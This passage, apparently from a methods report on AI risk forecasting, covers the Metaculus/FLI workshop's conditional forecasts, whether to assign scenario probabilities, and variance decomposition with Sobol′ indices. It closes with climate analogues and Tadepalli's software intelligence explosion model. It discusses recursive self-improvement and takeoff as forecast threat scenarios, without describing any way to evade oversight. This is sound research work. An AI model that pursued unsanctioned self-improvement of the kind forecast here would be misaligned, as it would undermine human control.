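Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, tried something closer to a full scenario matrix at a two-day workshop in 2023. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports that the organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030 with two uncertainties in mind. One was how abruptly AI would take off and whether one actor or several would lead, and the other was whether companies and countries would cooperate or compete. Experts then listed and ranked developments that would push the world towards each scenario, and the organisers turned the top twenty or so into forecasting questions.

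About 20 people took part, in mixed groups of technical experts, policy experts and at least one professional forecaster. Most questions were about either how likely a policy was if some event did or did not happen, or how likely an outcome was with and without a policy. The workshop therefore produced conditional forecasts about the drivers, but Aldred gives no probabilities for the four scenarios.

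One set of answers concerned recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without much human help. Participants considered a modest version, where a language model improves the surrounding software that lets it act as an agent. They gave this a 90% chance without restrictions on access to the API (the interface through which other programs call a model) and a 67% chance with restrictions that stop models from calling themselves. They thought such restrictions only 7% likely by 2027. The total-risk formula then gives 0.07 × 67% + 0.93 × 90%, or about 88%. If campaigners could raise the chance of restrictions to 50%, the total would fall to 78.5%.

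That calculation assumes that the restrictions cause the whole difference between 90% and 67%. The workshop's other answers give a reason to doubt it. The participants put the chance of having both API restrictions and export controls on powerful models at 5%, and the chance of self-improvement with both in place at 60%. So in five of the seven percentage points in which API restrictions exist, export controls exist too. For the average across all seven to be 67%, the figure for API restrictions alone has to be about 84%:

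$$\frac{5 \times 60\% + 2 \times 84.5\%}{7} = 67\%$$

On this reading, API restrictions achieve little by themselves, and most of the apparent benefit comes from the worlds that also have export controls. The participants may instead have answered 67% with API restrictions alone in mind. The medians fit both interpretations, which lead to very different advice. Rounding could also move the 84% by several points.

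The same problem affects any governance column, because a policy's adoption is also evidence about the conditions that led to it. Workshop participants gave American limits on training compute a 30% chance by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and 10% if it didn't. A forecaster who gave a catastrophe even odds and then learned only that the limits existed should move to 75%, since limits are three times as likely in worlds that have had one. If she is asked about the risk under strict limits, she will be thinking mostly of worlds where a catastrophe has already happened, so her answer may be high even if the limits work well. A treaty can make the risk look too low if governments sign one mainly when relations are already good.

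Statisticians distinguish between observing a condition and bringing it about. The total-risk formula uses the risk in worlds that end up with strict limits for whatever reason, but a minister considering imposing limits next month needs to know the risk that would follow from imposing them. Jackson and colleagues describe Judea Pearl's *do-calculus*, a mathematical framework for predicting the effects of deliberate interventions, as one of the tools that AI risk modelling can borrow. Organisers can also ask forecasters directly about the effect of imposing limits by supplying the reason for the policy, for example by telling them to assume that a close vote on an unrelated bill happened to bring the limits in.

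Another weakness is that the groups were small, averaging five or six people per question, and Aldred warns that the forecasts have "low to moderate resilience". If five forecasters are drawn at random from a larger population, their median has about a 10% chance of falling in the lowest quarter of that population's forecasts and about a 10% chance of falling in the highest quarter. With opinions as widely spread as in the 77-person epidemic survey, about one five-person panel in ten would report a risk below 0.005%, and another one in ten would report more than 1%. If a separate panel of five filled in each of nine cells, about two of the nine estimates would fall outside the middle half of expert opinion. Having the same people fill in every cell helps, because an unusually pessimistic panel then raises all nine estimates together, which distorts comparisons between cells less.

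Some of the workshop's answers are hard to reconcile. The participants' median estimate for the number of actors at the forefront of transformative AI was 4, with an upper quartile of 7. Yet they gave at least a 51% chance of more than 10 actors at the forefront in 2030, rising to 68% with compute restrictions. The questions refer to different times, so the answers don't strictly contradict each other, but the gap may well be due more to different small groups of people answering each question.

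A few of the forecast events have since happened. The participants gave a 15% chance that the United States would require reporting of large training runs by 2026. President Biden's executive order required it in October 2023, five months after the forecasts came out, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The participants also gave a 45% chance that open-source developers would match GPT-4 by 2027, which happened by early 2025. Both outcomes suggest that the participants expected slower change than occurred, though two outcomes are too few to show whether a group is well calibrated.

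### Whether to assign probabilities at all

Climate scientists argued about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios long before AI forecasters did. In 2000 the IPCC published a special report with 40 emissions scenarios and declined to say which were more likely. The following year it projected warming of between 1.4 and 5.8 °C by 2100, a range that depended heavily on those scenarios. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* that policymakers can't judge how serious such a range is without knowing how likely its upper end is. He argued that if the experts refused to give probabilities, the users would have to work out their own with less knowledge.

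Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had played leading roles in writing the scenarios, replied in *Nature* two months later. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated experiments and measured frequencies, neither of which is available for the future of a society. They feared that experts' probability estimates would be spurious and would hide the uncertainty they were meant to measure.

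The objection that scenarios have no observed frequencies would also rule out expert estimates of harm. Nobody has observed how often a world with accelerating AI and weak governance ends in catastrophe, so the objection applies equally to the 30% in the invented table and to every figure in the epidemic study. People who accept estimates of harm but reject probabilities for the scenarios need a different reason.

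A better reason to put probabilities only on the rows is that governance depends partly on the people reading the forecast. A government deciding whether to sign a treaty needs to compare the risk with and without it, and an estimate of its own chance of signing doesn't help. In the invented table, the average risk is 12% under weak governance, 6.25% under national governance and 2.75% under international governance. This comparison is valid only if governance causes the differences between columns. An insurer or a small country that can't influence governance still needs probabilities for the columns.

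The AI scenario teams that declined to give probabilities had other reasons. The Centre for Future Generations left likelihoods out because it wanted policymakers to take each future seriously and discuss the decisions that lead to it, rather than ask which path is most probable. The concern is sensible, since readers may stop at the scenario with the highest number, but leaving likelihoods out doesn't help an official who has money for only one precaution. GO-Science puts likelihoods outside the scope of its work and argues that, unlike risk, deep uncertainty can't be resolved by collecting data or calculating probabilities. Yet its key findings include several forecasts. One is that the market for frontier AI will probably stay highly concentrated until 2030, which already implies that some of its futures are more likely than others.

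The usual reply to both, from Schneider, is that users will supply weights anyway. The number of scenarios often determines those weights. GO-Science has two scenarios in which progress slows, two in which it continues and one in which it takes off. A reader who treats the five as equally likely gives take-off a 20% probability, although nobody at GO-Science chose that figure. In climate research, many impact studies used the highest emissions pathway as "business as usual", which gave it far more weight than its designers had intended.

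Equal weights don't always distort the total risk much. For the nine invented cells they give 7.8%, close to the earlier total, because they overstate the probability of both accelerating progress and international governance, and the two errors nearly cancel. A planner who prepares only for the middle cell is further off, because she is in effect assuming a risk of 4%.

Weights are unnecessary where some action works in every cell, but many precautions against AI risk are expensive and useful only in a few cells. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would certainly save $20 billion in one cell and nothing elsewhere, its expected savings exceed its cost when that cell is more than 5% likely. An official who rejects it either thinks the cell is less likely than that or is using some rule other than average cost, and it would be useful to know which.

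Ranges are a reasonable compromise. If experts can say only that accelerating progress is between 10% and 40% likely, with steady progress always twice as likely as slow, the total risk in the invented example runs from 5.5% to 10.2%. Real ranges can be wider. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, which came out of a three-hour forecasting workshop, gives a central forecast of 34% with a 90% confidence interval from 11% to 61%.

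For the probability of harm within each cell, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) recommends coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, when an event is new or very rare. Bands avoid the false precision of a figure like 7.85%, but they can hide the effect of a policy. If the bands run from 1% to 10% and from 10% to 100%, the 30% and 16% cells fall into the same band, and national governance appears not to reduce the risk from accelerating AI. The total could be anywhere from 2.8% to 28%. A team could use bands for the overall level of risk and ask experts separately how much each policy would reduce it, since they may agree on the proportional reduction even when they disagree on the level.

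Even a carefully weighted matrix won't settle the largest disagreements. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptics and people concerned about AI each spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project and could summarise one another's arguments well, but the median pair still differed by 22.7 percentage points on the probability of an existential catastrophe. One of the most informative questions they found that would resolve by 2030 was expected to narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points. Sceptics would presumably enter low probabilities in nearly every cell, and the concerned group high ones. Organisers would do better to publish both tables than to average them.

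## How variance decomposition ranks the drivers

An analyst can use a completed matrix to find which driver the forecast depends on most, as well as to calculate the total risk. The usual technique is *variance decomposition*, which divides the spread of a forecast into a share for each driver and a share for their interactions. A research funder might use the result to decide which uncertainty to study first.

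In the invented three-by-three table, the risk of catastrophe ranges from 1% to 30% across cells and averages 7.85%. The variance is the sum of each cell's squared distance from that average, weighted by the cell's probability. The cell with accelerating progress and weak governance is 22.15 points above the average and has a 10% probability, so it contributes $0.1 \times 22.15^2 \approx 49$ squared percentage points, about two thirds of the total variance of 72.73.

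### Dividing the variance between rows and columns

Suppose a forecaster learns which row of the table the world is in, but not which column. Her forecast moves from 7.85% to that row's average, which is 1.4%, 5.2% or 19.6%. Some spread remains within the row because she still doesn't know the column.

These two parts of the spread add up exactly. Let $Y$ be the risk in a cell, $T$ the technical state and $\mu$ the overall average, and write $E[Y \mid T]$ for the row average. A cell's distance from the overall average is its distance from the row average plus the row average's distance from the overall average:

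$$Y - \mu = (Y - E[Y \mid T]) + (E[Y \mid T] - \mu)$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each part plus twice their product. Within any one row, the second part is constant and the first part averages zero, so the product averages zero too. What remains is the *law of total variance*:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}(E[Y \mid T]) + E[\text{Var}(Y \mid T)]$$

The first term is the variance of the row averages, which is what the forecaster removes, on average, by learning the row. The second is the average variance within the rows, which is what she is left with. In the example, the first term is

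$$0.25 \times 1.4^2 + 0.5 \times 5.2^2 + 0.25 \times 19.6^2 - 7.85^2 = 48.4$$

This is 67% of the total variance. The same calculation with the column averages of 12%, 6.25% and 2.75% gives 13.1, or 18% of the total. The remaining 11.2, or 15%, is the interaction.

The interaction exists because the effects of the two drivers aren't additive. If they were, the risk under accelerating progress and weak governance would be 19.6 + 12 − 7.85 = 23.75%, but the table has 30%. The risk under slow progress and international governance would be −3.7%, which is impossible.

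A driver's share of the variance by itself is its *first-order index*, the expected share of the variance that someone would remove by learning that driver exactly. Its *total-effect index* adds its share in every interaction it takes part in. For driver $X_i$, with $X_{\sim i}$ standing for all the other drivers, the definitions are

$$S_i = \frac{\text{Var}(E[Y \mid X_i])}{\text{Var}(Y)} \qquad S_{Ti} = \frac{E[\text{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})]}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

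Sobol′ (2001) showed how to estimate such indices by simulation in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, and they are usually called Sobol′ indices.

| | Variance | First-order index | Total-effect index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical progress | 48.4 | 67% | 82% |
| Governance | 13.1 | 18% | 33% |
| Interaction | 11.2 | 15% | |

The total-effect indices add up to 115% because each includes the interaction. Learning the governance state removes 18% of the variance if the forecaster learns it first, but 33% if they already know the pace of progress. Nearly nine tenths of that 33% comes from the accelerating row, where governance moves the risk between 30% and 6%, while under slow progress governance hardly affects the risk.

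A driver can have a first-order index of zero and still be essential. For example, if two countries each choose one of two safety standards with equal probability, and the risk is high only if the standards don't match, learning one country's choice doesn't change the forecast. Both first-order indices are therefore zero, but both total-effect indices are 100%. An analyst who wants to drop unimportant drivers from a model should therefore look for a total effect near zero.

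The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, where a fall from 30% to 15% counts as much as a fall from 2% to 1%, technical progress in the example accounts for 76% of the variance, governance for 22% and interaction for only 2%. The interaction is small because moving from weak to national governance cuts the risk roughly in half in every row. An analyst who cares about expected harm should use percentage points, since half of 30% is a much bigger reduction than half of 2%. The logarithmic scale makes the simple underlying pattern easier to see.

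### Sampling a model that is too large to enumerate

An analyst can work through nine cells by hand, but a model whose drivers vary continuously has infinitely many combinations. For such models, analysts use *Monte Carlo simulation*, running the model many times with inputs drawn at random from their assumed distributions. The obvious way to estimate a first-order index is a double loop. The analyst fixes one driver at some value, runs the model many times while the other drivers vary, records the average output, and repeats this for many values of the fixed driver. With 1,000 values and 1,000 runs for each, a single driver takes a million runs.

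The *pick-freeze* method replaces the whole inner loop with one extra run. Sáo, Roustant and Maciel (2024), in *Fast pick-freeze estimation of Sobol' sensitivity maps using basis expansions*, describe a procedure that for a single driver works as follows:

1. Draw two complete and independent sets of inputs, $X$ and $Z$.
2. Run the model on $X$ and call the result $Y$.
3. Run it again with the driver of interest frozen at its value in $X$ and all the other drivers picked from $Z$. Call this result $Y^*$.
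4. Repeat many times, then divide the covariance of $Y$ and $Y^*$ by the variance of $Y$.

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Here the two runs share only the frozen driver, so any tendency to move together must come from it. For a given value of the driver, the two results are independent and have the same expected value. The average of their product is therefore the average of that expected value squared, and subtracting $\mu^2$ gives the quantity needed:

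$$\text{Cov}(Y, Y^*) = E\big[(E[Y \mid X_i])^2\big] - \mu^2 = \text{Var}(E[Y \mid X_i])$$

In the three-by-three example, the first draw might combine accelerating progress with weak governance, which has a risk of 30%. If we keep accelerating progress and redraw only governance, we might get national governance, which has a risk of 16%. Over many such pairs, the covariance between the first and second risks approaches 48.4, the figure the exact calculation gave for technical progress.

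To calculate a total-effect index, the analyst compares pairs of model runs in which only the driver of interest changes. Half the average squared difference between the paired results estimates that driver's total variance. Sáo and his co-authors credit this formula to Jansen. The pair of 30% and 16% differs only in governance, so it contributes $14^2/2 = 98$ to the estimate for governance. The average over many pairs approaches 24.3, which is 33% of 72.73.

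Estimating all the first-order and total-effect indices for $p$ drivers with $n$ draws takes $(p+2)n$ runs, according to *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021). Nine drivers and 1,000 draws would need 11,000 runs, which a simple spreadsheet model can complete quickly. Estimating an index for every possible group of drivers takes $2^p n$ runs, according to *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025), or 512,000 in this example. Most analysts therefore estimate only the two indices per driver. A difference between a driver's two indices shows that it interacts with at least one other driver, but doesn't identify which.

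Even the design that needs fewer runs can take too long if each run is slow. Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues (2026), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis*, give the example of a model with 99 inputs and a limit of 1,000 runs, which leaves only ten draws for each first-order index. Their alternative uses one ordinary random sample. The analyst sorts the runs by the value of one driver and pairs each run with the next in line. Neighbours have almost the same value of that driver, so they behave much like a pair of runs in which it is held fixed. The analyst can then sort the same sample again for every other driver. The method also works on simulations that somebody else ran for another purpose. Sorting needs a numerical driver, such as the growth rate of compute. For a driver like governance, with a few named states, the analyst can group the runs by state and compare the group averages.

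All these calculations assume that the drivers are independent. If governance responds to the pace of progress, part of the variance is shared between them, and their separate shares may no longer sum to the total variance.

### How the weights affect the ranking

The shares depend on the row and column probabilities as well as the risks in the cells. Suppose a second team accepts all nine risks in the example and the governance probabilities, but thinks accelerating progress is 80% likely.

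| Probabilities of slow, steady and accelerating progress | Total risk | Technical progress | Governance | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 7.9% | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| 0.05, 0.15, 0.80 | 16.5% | 36% | 56% | 8% |

The ranking reverses even though the two teams agree on what each driver does. The second team is already fairly sure about the pace of progress, so learning it would tell them less. They also expect acceleration, the row where governance matters most. If they were certain of acceleration, governance would account for all of the variance.

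A first-order index therefore reflects a forecaster's uncertainty at least as much as the world. It can change just because new evidence settles a question. It also depends on which states the analyst included in the table. For example, adding a fourth row with explosive progress and a 60% risk would raise the technical share even if that row were unlikely.

The remedy is to repeat the decomposition over the whole range of weights that informed people defend and see where the ranking changes. In the example, if steady progress stays twice as likely as slow progress and the probability of acceleration varies between 10% and 40%, technical progress always accounts for more than 60% of the variance and governance for less than 25%. Governance overtakes technical progress only when the probability of acceleration passes about 72%. Most disagreements about the weights therefore don't change this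 ranking, but someone who takes the jump in AI time horizons in early 2026 as the start of a lasting acceleration might well put that probability above 72%.

### Uncertainty about the forecast and about the event

The 67% is a share of the variation in forecast probability across cells, not of the uncertainty about whether a catastrophe happens, which is much larger.

To compare the two, count the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. An event with probability $p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)$, so for the total risk of 7.85% the variance is 0.0785 × 0.9215 = 0.0723. In the same units, the variance of the forecast is 0.0073. The law of total variance connects them, with $P$ for the risk in the cell and $H$ for the harm:

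$$\text{Var}(H) = \text{Var}(P) + E[P(1-P)]$$

Learning how both drivers turn out would thus remove only about 10% of the variance in whether the catastrophe happens. Technical progress accounts for 6.7 percentage points of that, governance for 1.8 and their interaction for 1.5. The other 90% remains once the cell is known. Some of it is chance, and some comes from drivers that the table leaves out, such as how well a particular company guards its models.

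The 10% is also an average over the cells, and bad news can increase the uncertainty. If someone learns that the world is heading for accelerating progress and weak governance, her estimate of the risk rises from 7.85% to 30%, and the variance of the event rises to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, almost three times what it was. The news is still very useful, because precautions that seemed too expensive before may be worth buying at the higher risk, even though the catastrophe will probably not happen in either case.

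The analyst can prevent the misreading by naming the quantity whenever she reports a share and publishing the share of event variance alongside it. This matters most when comparing studies. Tadepalli, for example, calculates his indices for a yes-or-no outcome, so they are not directly comparable with the 67%.

### Drivers that nobody can change, and rare extreme losses

A driver with a large share of the variance may still be a poor target for policy. For example, a medium-sized country has little influence over how fast American and Chinese companies improve their models, even if its own risk depends heavily on that pace. A driver's share of the variance reflects the forecaster's uncertainty about it, but choosing a policy requires knowing how far an action would move the driver and how much the risk would then change.

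In the example, shifting ten percentage points of probability from weak to international governance would reduce the total risk by 0.1 × (12 − 2.75), or about 0.9 points. Shifting the same amount from accelerating to steady progress would reduce it by 1.4 points. If a government could achieve the first shift but only a fifth of the second, governance would be the better target, despite having less than a third of the variance that technical progress has. (These figures assume that governance causes the differences between the columns.)

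If everyone were certain that governance would stay weak, its variance would be zero, and so would its index. Yet the risk would be 12%, and replacing weak governance with international governance would still reduce it to 2.75%. Ranking feasible actions by how much risk they remove and by their cost avoids this problem.

Sobol′ indices have another weakness when the outcome is the size of a loss. They describe fluctuations around the average, and as Gamboa and colleagues note, they are less suitable for someone interested in the tail of the distribution. For example, an invented model might have two independent sources of loss. A coin flip decides whether AI-assisted fraud costs nothing or $100 million. There is also a one-in-1,000 chance of an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure that costs $1 billion.

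| Measure | Fraud | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variance in losses | 71% | 29% |
| Cramér–von Mises index | 99% | 0.5% |
| Share of the variance in whether losses exceed $500 million | 0% | 100% |

Variance ranks fraud as the main problem, although only the attack can push losses above $100 million. The second row uses an index that Gamboa and colleagues recommend when variance is too narrow a measure. For each level of loss, the index measures how much knowing a driver's value changes the probability that losses stay at or below that level. It then averages these changes, weighting each level by how often the model produces it, so the rare attack has almost no effect on the result. An index based on the whole distribution can evidently be worse than variance for this purpose.

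An analyst can handle this case by choosing the disaster threshold in advance and decomposing the variance in whether losses exceed it. The threshold has to reflect a real concern, such as the loss that would bankrupt an insurer, because the choice can change the ranking. The analyst also needs to run the model enough times for the disaster to occur. In 1,000 random runs of this example, there is a 37% chance that the attack never occurs, and the analyst would then conclude that fraud accounts for everything.

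### What climate researchers found

The best-known variance decomposition in climate research comes from Hawkins and Sutton's *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (2009). They used 15 global climate models and three of the emissions scenarios the IPCC published in 2000 to get 45 temperature predictions for the 21st century, and divided the variance among three sources.

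*Internal variability* is the climate's natural fluctuation, estimated by fitting a smooth curve to each prediction and measuring how far the yearly temperatures strayed from it. *Model uncertainty* is the spread among the climate models' smooth curves under the same emissions. *Scenario uncertainty* is the spread among the three emissions scenarios after averaging over the models.

The ranking depends on how far ahead the forecast is. In the first decade, internal variability accounts for 40% to 60% of the total variance in most regions. By the fourth decade, model uncertainty dominates almost everywhere and exceeds 70% at high latitudes. By the ninth, emissions matter most over much of the globe, though model uncertainty remains the largest source at high latitudes. The choice of emissions scenario makes little difference for about the first 30 years because the climate responds slowly.

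An AI matrix probably has a similar pattern. The OECD's continuing and accelerating trajectories are still almost the same after one year, so the choice between them can hardly account for most of the variance in a one-year forecast, but it could easily do so in a five-year forecast. A ranking of AI drivers therefore needs to state the year it applies to, and a team that forecasts both 2027 and 2035 will probably need to publish two rankings.

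Hawkins and Sutton also asked which uncertainty research could reduce. Better climate science can narrow model uncertainty however far ahead the forecast looks. It can also reduce internal variability for roughly the next decade if forecasters start their models from the observed state of the oceans. In one study, this halved the error variance for the first decade. Better climate science can't reduce uncertainty about what governments will do about emissions. Reducing one source of uncertainty also reduces the total by a smaller proportion. If a source makes up half of the total, cutting it by a fifth cuts the total by only a tenth.

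Their method has limits that also apply to AI. They assumed that the three sources of uncertainty don't interact, but they calculated model uncertainty as the average spread within each scenario. This makes it a total effect, which includes any interaction between models and scenarios. Applying the same method to the three-by-three table, with governance in place of the climate models, would raise governance's share from 18% to 33%. They also stress that they measured how far predictions differ from one another, not how far they are from the truth. Agreement among fifteen models, or among a panel of AI experts, therefore doesn't show that their predictions are correct.

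In *Sensitivity of projected long-term CO2 emissions across the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, Marangoni, Tavoni and colleagues (2017) tested which social and economic drivers affect emissions in the scenarios. Using six integrated assessment models, they changed five groups of drivers from their settings in SSP2 (middle of the road) to those in SSP1 (sustainability) or SSP3 (regional rivalry).

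Their results are percentage changes in emissions instead of shares of variance, but the logic is related. To measure a driver's individual effect, they changed only that driver. To measure its total effect, they compared a run in which every driver had changed with one in which every driver except that one had. Each model needed 23 runs to cover both societies, whereas testing every combination would have taken 63. The table gives the median total effects on cumulative carbon dioxide emissions without a climate policy.

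| Driver | To SSP1, 2010–2050 | To SSP1, 2050–2090 | To SSP3, 2010–2050 | To SSP3, 2050–2090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used per unit of GDP | −10% | −21% | +9% | +24% |
| GDP per person | +5% | +12% | −9% | −44% |
| Fossil fuel availability | −2% | −5% | +4% | +17% |
| Low-carbon technology | −2% | −4% | +2% | +4% |
| Population | −1% | −5% | 0% | +1% |
| All drivers together | −12% | −27% | +13% | +10% |

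Energy use and income matter most in both directions, but they have opposing effects on emissions. SSP1 is more efficient than SSP2, which lowers emissions, and also richer, which raises them. In the move to SSP3 before 2050, their median effects cancel out exactly, so comparing only the complete scenarios would hide the size of each effect. A variance share has no sign, so it would show that both drivers are important but not that their effects oppose each other. An AI team can preserve this information by publishing the row and column averages along with the indices.

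Interactions were substantial too. Raising incomes to the SSP1 level alone increased emissions up to 2050 by a median of 8%, but the total effect was only 5%, because extra income adds less to emissions in a society that uses energy efficiently. The models' estimates also varied widely, from 2% to 29% for the effect of energy use before 2050 in the move to SSP3.

Population looks almost irrelevant before 2050, partly because model results are less sensitive to it than to other drivers and partly because the scenarios diverge on it only gradually. When Marangoni and colleagues adjusted the results for how far each driver had moved, the ranking changed somewhat, and fossil fuels and low-carbon technology became more important. A driver in an AI matrix can also look unimportant just because its states are close together. If the rows run from a complete stall to superintelligence while the columns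 cover only minor variations on current law, technical progress will rank first regardless of how much governance could change the outcome.

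## Which drivers dominate in published AI models

Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy centre GovAI, has published a full variance decomposition for the question of whether AI research could speed itself up without more computing power or more researchers. He calls such a self-sustaining acceleration a *software intelligence explosion*. It would fall in the top technical row of almost any scenario matrix, so its causes are worth ranking even though his model leaves out governance.

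### Two conditions for a software intelligence explosion

In Tadepalli's model, AI research consists of many tasks that complement one another, so a neglected task holds back the rest. AI can improve in *capability*, the share of research tasks it can do, and in *efficiency*, the amount of research it produces on those tasks per unit of compute. Compute here covers running finished models as automated researchers, but not training models or running experiments.

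Improving efficiency or capability alone is not enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people become the bottleneck. Under his central assumptions, if AI could do half of the tasks, even unlimited compute would raise research output to only about six times what the human researchers could produce alone. If only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more tasks, and the total supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

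The improvements also have to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With $A$ for the level of AI technology and $R$ for research output, technology grows at the rate

$$g_A = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here $\delta$ is a constant, $\lambda$ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates only if $R^{\lambda}$ rises faster than $A^{\beta}$. Nobody can measure $A$ directly because technology has no natural unit. But in a period of steady growth the two must have risen at the same rate, so $\lambda g_R = \beta g_A$, where $g_R$ is the growth rate of research input. Tadepalli uses this equation to replace the unobservable quantities with growth rates that people have measured. An explosion then requires both of these ratios to exceed one:

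$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R} \qquad\qquad r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

The first, the efficiency return, is how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. The second, the capability return, is how many times the limit that human-only tasks put on research output doubles for the same increase in input. The table lists the six inputs. The growth rates are natural logarithms of the yearly growth factor, so 0.92 means growth of 2.5x a year.

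| Input | Baseline | Range | Meaning of the baseline and range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency progress, $g_\nu$ | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 2.5x a year (1.5x to 7.5x) |
| Research input growth, $g_R$ | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 2.4x a year (1.9x to 3.2x) |
| Time-horizon growth, $g_h$ | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | Doubles every 131 days (161 to 107) |
| Software share of horizon growth, $s$ | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | The rest comes from more training compute |
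| Task-length index, $k$ | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | Each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the remaining human-only work (30% to 73%) |
| Substitution between tasks, $\sigma$ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | At 0, no task can make up for another |

The capability ratio takes more inputs because there is no public list of which AI research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task up to its time horizon and none beyond it, then estimates how much research work consists of longer tasks. His baseline estimate of $k$ is based on just 15 tasks, all longer than four hours. When he includes all tasks longer than one hour, the estimate falls from 1.31 to 0.52.

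At the baseline values, the efficiency return is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, and the capability return is 3.45. Each doubling of cumulative research input therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the factor of two needed to keep the process going. The same doubling raises the ceiling set by human-only tasks about 11-fold.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times, independently of one another.

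| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns exceed one (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability return exceeds one | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return exceeds one | 7% |
| Neither exceeds one | 7% |

The 49% figure is the share of draws from distributions that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence. He warns that it is not the probability of an explosion, and he doesn't think data this noisy can support a precise probability. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since it has the lower return in 80% of draws.

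### How the six inputs share the uncertainty

The outcome is yes or no in each draw, and its first-order indices are as follows.

| Learning this input exactly | Expected reduction in variance |
|---|---|
| Efficiency progress | 45% |
| Research input growth | 11% |
| Task-length index | 2% |
| Substitution between tasks | 2% |
| Software share | 1% |
| Time-horizon growth | 0% |
| All five inputs other than efficiency progress, together | 24% |

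Efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the variance, and the five smaller inputs jointly account for 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency progress and those inputs, so the total-effect index of efficiency progress is 45% plus 31%, or 76%. The separate shares of the five smaller inputs add up to only 16%, so the other eight points of their joint share come from interactions among them.

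Interactions of this size are normal when an outcome requires two things at once. If a prize depends on two coins both landing heads, each coin accounts for a third of the variance and their interaction accounts for the rest, because the second coin makes no difference once the first lands tails. Tadepalli's model behaves similarly. Among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, none produces an explosion, whatever the values of the other four inputs, because efficiency grows at less than about 0.66 a year and research input grows at 0.64 or more. Among the fifth with the fastest efficiency progress, 85% produce an explosion, and the other inputs determine which draws do not.

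A simpler test that changes one input at a time from its baseline would miss part of this. Only efficiency progress and research input growth can reverse the baseline result on their own. The capability condition still holds if the task-length index alone is set to its lowest value (a capability return of 1.37) or substitution alone is set to zero (1.35), but the return falls to about 0.5 if both inputs take their lowest values together. In the simulation, the capability condition fails in roughly one draw in seven.

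Efficiency's 45% share of the variance could well be too low. Tadepalli pools four estimates of efficiency progress, ranging from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. He sets the spread of the pooled distribution by averaging the uncertainty each source reports, so it barely reflects the disagreement between sources. The 0.09 estimate has a sixth of the weight in the average but lies far below the range he draws from. If a sixth of the draws used it, efficiency would fail in all of them, and its share of the variance would probably rise.

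Research input is also more uncertain than its 11% suggests. The baseline uses staff growth at the leading laboratories since late 2022. Counting compute for experiments as a research input raises the growth rate to about 1.15, the top of Tadepalli's range. The baseline efficiency return then falls to 0.8, which rules out an explosion. Counting research and engineering staff across the whole sector would instead lower the growth rate to about 23% a year, well outside that range, and raise the efficiency return to more than 4. The uncertainty is partly about what to measure, so more data on headcounts won't resolve it.

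The model would leave out important factors even if all six inputs were estimated perfectly. It holds physical compute fixed, which is reasonable for a rapid software explosion but not for a ten-year forecast. It also assumes that experiments need no compute, although a compute shortage could be one of the biggest obstacles. It includes no laws, treaties or company policies. Any omitted driver has a share of zero in the decomposition, so the results can't support the claim that efficiency progress matters more to AI risk than governance does.

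### Other takeoff and growth models

Newer models draw on Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, mostly for its parameters. For example, Tadepalli cites Davidson's value of 0.67 for substitution between tasks but adopts 0.61 from Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025).

*GATE* simulates the whole economy. Investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute. More effective compute automates more tasks, which raises output, and part of that output pays for further investment. Epoch AI provides a playground where anyone can change the settings and see the results. This makes one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis convenient, but calculating variance shares also requires giving each setting a probability distribution and running the model many times. The paper has no chapter or appendix devoted to variance decomposition.

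Tadepalli's ranking can't be assumed to hold for *GATE*. Substitution between tasks accounts for only 2% of the variance in his model, largely because the capability condition usually holds by a wide margin. In *GATE*, the same kind of parameter affects how much unautomated work limits economic output every year, so it could easily rank much higher. *GATE* also projects different outcomes, namely output, consumption and investment, none of which measures the risk of catastrophe. Its investment decisions come from an imaginary planner who maximises the value of future consumption. Users can simulate some policies, but the model doesn't include rival governments or companies that break the rules.

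The AI Futures Project's takeoff forecast for *AI 2027* gives a large role to AI with superhuman research taste, or skill at choosing which research directions to pursue. Tadepalli counts better taste only as greater efficiency on one task, so his variance shares don't measure how much that skill matters. The project's model also measures research in a single unit, like the standard growth models in economics, so enough mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one. Tadepalli built his model to avoid this. The two models' uncertain inputs therefore don't match one for one, and their variance shares couldn't be compared directly even if both had them.

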